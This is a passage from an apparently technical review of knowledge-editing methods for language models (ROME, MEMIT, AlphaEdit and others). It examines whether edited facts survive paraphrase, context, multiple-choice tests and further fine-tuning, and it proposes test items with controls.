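| Fine-tuning | 49.5% | 30.7% | 29.1% |
| MEND | 35.2% | 34.5% | 33.7% |
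| ROME | 55.0% | 61.7% | 38.4% |
| MEMIT | 52.8% | 40.2% | 37.2% |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5% | 68.2% | 34.5% |

On the same facts, AlphaEdit scored between 84% and 92% on paraphrases under the lenient rule, which compares probabilities. The scoring rule doesn't explain the contrast, because under the same rule the old answer was more probable than the new one in 73.6% of cases after a Wikipedia summary.

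Xie and colleagues first edited the model with ROME, MEMIT and MEND, and kept only the prompts that brought back the old answer after at least one of those edits. This selection raises all the rates, so they aren't failure rates for edits in general. But it doesn't explain why AlphaEdit did worse than ROME on the first two kinds of text, since they didn't use AlphaEdit to choose the prompts.

Xie and colleagues traced the reversals to two places in the model. In the early layers, the added text weakens how the new answer builds up at the subject's name. In the later layers, certain attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, carry the old answer to the position where the model predicts the next word. After ROME edits to Llama 3, switching off the most prominent of these heads lowered the old answer's average probability from 57.2% to 35.6% and raised the new answer's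 from 16.5% to 20.7%. This suggests that the heads contribute to the reversals, but the old answer usually remained more probable.

They take this as evidence that the heads hold the original knowledge. But the added text usually contains the old answer, so some heads may be copying it from there. A simple control would be to mention a third person, Carla Nunes, who never ran X. If the model then answered "Nunes" as often as it answers "Berg" after a mention of Berg, copying would explain the errors whether or not the model still stored the old fact.

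### Choosing between the two answers

*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* reports a test in which Llama 3 8B, after 1,000 zsRE edits, had to choose between the old and new answers to each question. The edits corrected the model's own mistakes. For example, it had named Aubert as the discoverer of the asteroid 14 Irene, and the edit changed this to John Russell Hind. The study uses the term "surface compliance" for cases where a model writes the new answer but doesn't choose it from the options.

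| | Writes new answer | Writes it for paraphrase | Chooses new answer | Chooses it after a passage supporting the old answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 18.1% | 16.3% | 33.7% | 14.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0% | 67.8% | 79.4% | 5.9% |
| RLEdit | 72.5% | 64.8% | 41.9% | 15.9% |
| UltraEdit | 58.5% | 49.2% | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Editing with RLEdit or UltraEdit, an editor that needs no training, led the model to write many new answers but hardly changed which answer it chose. For at least 30.6% of the facts, the RLEdit model wrote the new answer but didn't choose it. When "uncertain" was added as an option, both edited models picked the new answer less often than the unedited model did. RLEdit's paraphrase score was only 3 points below AlphaEdit's, so a paraphrase test would have shown almost none of this difference.

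The study concludes that these editors don't replace the stored belief. The edits may instead affect the names the model writes but not the letters it chooses. As with the true-or-false test, a control on unedited facts would help distinguish between these explanations.

The last column needs similar caution. A single passage supporting the old answer cut AlphaEdit's rate from 79.4% to 5.9%, below that of the unedited model. The passages were unusually persuasive, because the unedited model had written them and the study kept only those after which it repeated its old answer. The unedited model also followed passages that supported the new answer, choosing that answer 88.5% of the time. Users often want a model to rely on the text they supply, so changing its answer after a false passage is weaker evidence of a failed update than changing it after a mere mention of the old answer.

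### Further training

Developers often adapt a model to a new task after updating its facts. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues tested whether the edits survive this further training in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (2026). Across 254 configurations, they edited models with MEMIT, AlphaEdit or MEND, then fine-tuned them on data unrelated to the edits, mostly commonsense questions. They trained either all the weights or only a small set of added ones, using LoRA or its variant DoRA. The models were GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, all released before 2025.

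The table gives success rates on the edited wording after 10,000 zsRE edits.

| | Before further training | After LoRA | After training all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 96.6% | 66.5% | 89.4% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 89.8% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 62.6% | 20.3% | 63.4% |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 62.3% | 25.8% | 22.1% |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 48.6% | 48.6% | 14.0% |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 84.3% | 46.0% | 24.4% |

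Most combinations lost many edits, but the amount varied too much to support a general rule. Cheng and colleagues report that training all the weights does more harm on average, with a relative loss of 38% on zsRE, against about 29% for LoRA. The average for full training combines losses of 4.5% for GPT-J and 74% for Llama 2.

They also report that for GPT-J with AlphaEdit and LoRA, 25.27% of the individual edits that succeeded before the further training failed after it. That can't be right if the success rates in the table also count whole edits, because a fall from 89.8% to 50.0% would require at least 44% of the successful edits to fail. The table's rates are probably computed per token, as zsRE scores often are.

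Further training can harm paraphrases more than the edited wording. In an experiment with 1,000 CounterFact edits made by AlphaEdit, further training reduced success on the edited wording from 100% to 90.6% and success on paraphrases from 95.8% to 77.0%. Cheng and colleagues label the model as Llama 2, but the figures for the edited wording match their results for GPT-2 XL. A developer who tested only the edited wording would have seen a drop of 9.4 points, half the 18.8-point drop on paraphrases.

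In the same experiment, success on paraphrases fell to 54.4% when Cheng and colleagues left the edited layers alone and trained only the others, which they had expected to preserve the edits. In each of six comparisons, paraphrase scores were lower after training on HotpotQA, a set of multi-step factual questions, than after training on commonsense questions. The average difference was about 10 points.

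When further training erases an edit, the old answer doesn't always return. One edit changed a model's answer for the workplace of the engraver Laurent Cars from Paris to Philadelphia, but after further training the answer was London. Developers should record which answer replaces the new one, because a return to Paris would suggest that the old fact had survived the edit, whereas London might be a guess.

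### Reversing an update

Lee and colleagues want the old knowledge to remain in the model. They argue that a developer may need to reverse an update, for example after a malicious attempt to overwrite facts. In their LoRA system, turning off the added module restores the old model exactly.

This doesn't teach the model when each answer was true. "Who ran X in 2024?" resembles the stored question "Who runs X?", so the switch would probably turn on the new module, which has learned only "Tomas Ruiz". CuQA doesn't test questions about the past and leaves outdated facts out of the source questions, so its scores don't measure how well a system preserves old answers. A developer who wants reversible updates can turn off the module and check whether the model names Berg again.

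Reversing an update by editing the model again is less reliable. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* reports an experiment in which three rounds of edits changed the same 1,000 facts to the correct answers, then to false ones, then back. In the multiple-choice test, the model edited with AlphaEdit chose the correct answer 79.4% of the time after the first round and 56.8% after the third. Accuracy fell from 41.9% to 27.8% with RLEdit and from 37.3% to 34.2% with UltraEdit.

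The study attributes this to traces of the conflicting edits. But by the third round, each model had also received three times as many edits as after the first, and additional edits can cause damage even when they don't conflict. Three rounds of edits to different facts would distinguish between the two explanations. Either explanation is a reason for the developer to keep a copy of the old weights.

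### Questions to add to the test

A developer can add a few items per fact to an ordinary paraphrase test. The table uses the change at company X as an example and gives a control for each item.

| Item | Example | Right answer | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier date, after the name | Who ran X in 2024? | Anna Berg | The same question before the update |
| Earlier date, before the name | In 2024, who ran X? | Anna Berg | The same question before the update |
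| Recent date | Who was running X in June 2026? | Tomas Ruiz | A dated question about a fact that hasn't changed |
| Mention of the old answer | Anna Berg gave a speech in Oslo. Who runs X now? | Tomas Ruiz | The same prompt with Carla Nunes |
| Choice of answers | Who runs X now, Anna Berg or Tomas Ruiz? | Tomas Ruiz | A similar choice about an unchanged fact |

Each item needs several wordings, including some that the developer keeps out of training. If the update included dated questions, the test should use different years as well as different wording. The dates should also avoid the period when the answer changed. "Who was mayor of Toronto in 2023?" has more than one right answer, because Tory left office that February and Chow took over in July.

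The scorer should count a fact as correctly updated only if the model gets both the present and the past right. Separate averages don't show how often it does, because a model that correctly answers 80% of the questions about the present and 80% of those about the past may get both right for as few as 60% of the facts. The scoring rule must also reject replies that name both people without saying who held the post when. Huang and colleagues accept any reply that contains the right name, so "Anna Berg or Tomas Ruiz" could pass both questions.

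If the developer plans to train the model further, the whole test should be run again afterwards, with the same questions and scoring. Let $S_0$ be the set of facts that pass before the further training and $S_1$ the set that pass after it. The share of successful updates that survive is

$$\frac{|S_0 \cap S_1|}{|S_0|}.$$

The developer should calculate the same share for unchanged facts that the model knew before the update. If the model retains 70% of the updates but 95% of the unchanged facts, the updates are more fragile than its older knowledge. If both figures are 70%, the further training is causing general forgetting, and a different editing method may not help.
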